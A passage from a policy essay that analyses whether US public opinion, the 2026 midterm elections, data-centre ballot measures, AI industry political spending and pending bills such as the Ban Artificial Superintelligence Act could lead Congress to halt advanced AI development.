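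By 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the warning channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. None of this limits what a company in either country may build. Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors check compliance with a treaty, but that may take a long time. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 but did not agree to limit the number of their long-range nuclear missiles until 1972.

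## How opinion becomes votes and laws

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Connecticut, the US Senate voted on a bill to require background checks for more gun buyers. About nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported such checks. The bill got 54 votes to 46 and failed, because the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate.

The argument's seventh premise is that institutions turn opinion into law. The gun bill met three common obstacles. First, the issue had low salience for the majority, that is, few supporters of the bill chose their senators on the issue, while many opponents did. Second, the National Rifle Association organised the opponents. Third, the Senate's 60-vote rule gave them a veto point, a stage at which a minority or a single official can block a bill. Polls may also have exaggerated support for the bill. Maine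 voters rejected wider background checks in 2016 by about 52% to 48%.

### Whose opinions predict policy

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each about whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. Gilens and Page estimated support among people on middle incomes and people richer than 90% of the country, noted which side the big interest groups took, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

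Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people, the rich and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. When they put all the groups into one statistical model, the views of the rich and of interest groups still mattered, but those of middle-income people had almost no effect. Policy also often stayed the same whatever the public wanted. Even changes that 80% of the public favoured happened only about 43% of the time.

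Critics replied that the middle class and the rich usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir argued that when two groups' opinions are so similar, the model can't reliably separate their influence. Gilens and Page answer that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too are lucky, and that this doesn't make them influential.

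For AI, the bias towards inaction matters more than this dispute, because it makes any new law unlikely, especially a drastic one. If Gilens and Page are also right that the rich have more influence over policy, a stop would be even less likely. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, university graduates, who tend to earn more, were about half as likely as others to choose a temporary ban over guardrails.

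### How a mild law could use up the demand for a strong one

Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in 1995. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room warms up. In his model, the public's demand for more of a policy is

*R* = *P*\* − *P*

where *P*\* is how much of the policy people want and *P* is how much they think they have. *R* can fall although nobody wants less than before, simply because the government has supplied more. Wlezien tested this on American spending. Support for more defence spending was very high in 1980, for instance, and collapsed within a few years as Reagan's military build-up went ahead.

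Demand for AI regulation is high, as the model would predict for a country with few federal rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March only 8% of Americans said the government had done too much to regulate AI, while the roughly two-thirds mentioned earlier said too little. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% said too little. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. The order evidently satisfied few people, since the share saying "too little" was no lower in Annenberg's summer interviews.

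A law requiring audits and off switches might satisfy many more voters. Only 21% preferred a temporary ban to guardrails. If Congress passed guardrails that people trusted, the share demanding further action could therefore fall from about two-thirds towards a fifth. This gives campaigners for a stop some reason to fear a popular safety law, though most would think it better than nothing.

The thermostat model requires people to notice what the government does, and many AI rules will be too technical for that. Mary Layton Atkinson and three colleagues argued in 2021 that the model describes issues where the parties fight over how much government should do, but not issues like gay rights, where opinion moved in one direction for decades while the law changed. A disaster could also raise *P*\* faster than Congress raised *P*.

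### When nobody is watching

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains how companies can win even when most people would disagree with them. He studied rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan on hostile bids, in which one company tries to buy another against its managers' wishes. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Voters weren't interested, so politicians had little to gain from learning the subject and relied on the managers' expertise. Business did worse on executive pay, an issue that angered newspaper readers.

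Eileen Keller, who studied banking rules after the financial crisis, argued that business can win even when the public is paying attention. Food companies in California did so when they defeated a proposal to label GM food that had led by 36 points.

AI companies have won political fights over regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them and be able to shut them down. Much of the industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

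By late 2026 voters were paying attention to AI, but mainly to data centres, which they can see. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar ban, officials would still have to decide which systems have "precursor" abilities, probably in technical meetings that few voters would follow. On Culpepper's account, companies would have the most success in such meetings.

### What voters said mattered

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national test of whether Americans vote on AI. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) gives results from a national exit poll in which 79,668 voters rated how much each of five issues had mattered to their vote.

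| Issue | Crucial or major factor | Minor factor or none |
|---|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% | 10% |
| Cost of living | 89% | 11% |
| Iran war | 74% | 26% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% | 27% |
| AI and data centres | 56% | 44% |

The 56% is high for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections, but the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major (the five percentages add up to 382). When Jain's poll let voters choose only two issues, 6% chose AI. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter whose electricity bill had doubled could call the subject crucial without ever having thought about superintelligence.

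Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that these voters were also more opposed to a data centre in their own community.

Opposition to data centres didn't necessarily change votes. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted Republican, though their party's president was the industry's most vocal supporter. In Wisconsin, respondents to a Marquette poll before the election strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

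### Forty votes out of forty-one

Local ballot measures isolate the subject better, because people voting on a data centre don't have to weigh it against the Iran war. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that, once all 41 such measures in ten states were counted, voters had favoured new limits or requirements in 40. CNBC and Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of American elections, reached the same tally. The count of 33 mentioned at the start came from election night, when about a dozen measures were still undecided. Other trackers define a data-centre measure differently, and the one in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) has 44 restrictions passing. The tallies agree that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to add a review of certain industrial projects.

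The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) has a misleading headline. No state voted as a whole, and the article lists at least six places that chose outright bans. Many measures were much narrower. A common one in the Midwest capped a site's electricity demand at 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary data centres but not the giant ones that AI companies want. Others imposed a delay, for example of 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day.

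Unlike the nuclear freeze referendums, these votes cost towns money, because a town that turns away a data centre loses construction work and property taxes. In CBS's earlier polling, more people thought data centres were good for local tax revenue than bad, so many voters probably knew they were giving up money. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed the developments, and nearly 80% did in Joliet, Illinois.

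But the towns also benefited directly. Residents complained mainly about electricity bills, pollution, noise, water and having no say, and keeping a data centre out deals with several of those at once. A stop to AI development would offer voters only a lower risk of a disaster they have never seen. OpenAI also responded to the local complaints without slowing down, promising two days after the election to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity and infrastructure.

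Local refusals have not slowed the industry much so far. *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts were due to open by 2027. A company refused by one county can try another. Statewide moratoriums would be harder to avoid, and *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the new governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have promised them. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030. If several large states kept such promises, training more powerful models would become slower and more expensive, but it would still be legal.

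### Why so many Republicans lost

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Several winners had campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points, Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

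Newsweek reported the day after the election that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost were "boosters" on its AI scorecard. This would be evidence that Republicans lost these seats because of AI only if boosters were rarer among the Republicans who kept their seats. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if no voter had cared about AI.

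Republicans also lost ground nearly everywhere, including among groups with no special reason to care about data centres. Catholics swung towards Democrats by 16 points and voters under 30 by 35, Townhall reports. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. In this one, nearly two-thirds of voters blamed Trump for high prices, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. Keith Durkin, who directs a policy institute at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that it is hard to draw "a direct causal line" from data centres to candidates' defeats, because voters' anger about the centres is tied to the cost of living.

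A fairer test would compare the swing in counties that had a data-centre dispute with the swing in similar counties that had none, because the national result doesn't isolate the effect of data centres. If Republicans lost three more points in the counties with disputes, data centres would be a plausible reason.

A few winning candidates did call for a stop. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, has proposed banning superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Their victories show that a candidate can hold these positions and win, at least in a very good year for Democrats, but not that the positions won them votes. This is useful evidence for the fourth premise,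 about looking foolish.

### What the AI money bought

Two networks of political groups spent heavily to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Public First, which is not the London polling firm of the same name, wants stronger safeguards. Half of the $80 million its campaign group had raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

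| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

(NDTV Profit published these figures soon after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.)

Leading the Future's 85% success rate overstates its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. The biggest exception was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the losing side, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

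Leading the Future had its most notable success in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. It spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The defeat may still have frightened other legislators. It also angered OpenAI's staff, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation.

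Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, more than both AI networks spent on everything. The industry therefore faced heavy opposing spending as well as hostile public opinion. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes a Republican lobbyist who said the slogan "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to.

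Donors can influence legislation without winning elections, because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Public First would oppose Leading the Future over audits, but it might not over a stop, since its backers also promote AI and Anthropic would have to halt its own work. No network of comparable size seems to be funding efforts to stop AI development.

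### Bills and laws by early December 2026

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December. The main proposals range from lower electricity bills to a permanent ban.

| Proposal | What it would do | Would it be a stop? | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Protect electricity customers from data centres' costs, among other things | No | Senate voted 73–25 on 9 November to take it up |
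| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports | Only for a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut systems down | Only for systems that cause certain catastrophes | Ted Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist | Yes, a conditional pause | Ro Khanna reportedly plans to introduce it |
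| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Yes, both kinds | Introduced in both chambers in September |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a company's work on a model. A president who takes the danger seriously could have the secretary use that power quickly, but Trump's commerce secretary would be unlikely to use it.

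Support for the FRONTIER Act may be narrowing as the bill gets stronger. In November Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote it, proposed adding audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She also wants stricter state laws to remain in force. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes when Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December. Democrats also disagreed about which committees should handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel because it would take work away from them.

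States have passed more AI regulation than Congress has, but nothing close to a halt in development. California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the industry asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued and before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

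The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order and proposed agency policy, but Congress has not passed a statute that would do so. Companies still want one national standard. At a debate on 1 December, a Republican legislator from Utah objected to a federal proposal to block certain state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

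### What a ban would need

Current bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Suppose every member votes and every Democrat supports the ban.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
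| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats could avoid the second step by changing the Senate's rules, which takes a simple majority, but the president could still veto a ban. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He seems to have meant AI in general, since he had just decided to call it "super intelligence" in government documents. But he wants to encourage all AI and calls an AI takeover a hoax, so he would almost certainly veto a ban on the most dangerous kind.

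An override would then need 42 Republicans across the two chambers. None of the dozen or so Republicans who called AI's risks serious in September was on record as wanting a stop. The assumption about Democrats is also generous. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported, stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Ben McAdams of Utah wants guardrails but hopes AI might cure cancer.

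Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, on the annual defence bill, which members of both parties felt they had to pass. In November 2026 legislators were trying to use that year's defence bill to restrict chip sales to China, with support from both parties' leaders in the House. Export restrictions suit a defence bill because they hold back a rival, whereas many Republicans would see a ban on American superintelligence as holding back the United States.

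Even if Congress overrode a veto, enforcing a ban would depend on Trump, because his Justice Department would decide whom to prosecute. The Act's pause ends only once the new department is staffed and has written its rules, so a president who refused to fill the posts would legally prolong the pause. A president who wanted to end it could staff the department with people who would quickly write weak rules. Unless Trump changes his mind, the earliest a ban could have a president's support is January 2029, when the next presidential term begins.
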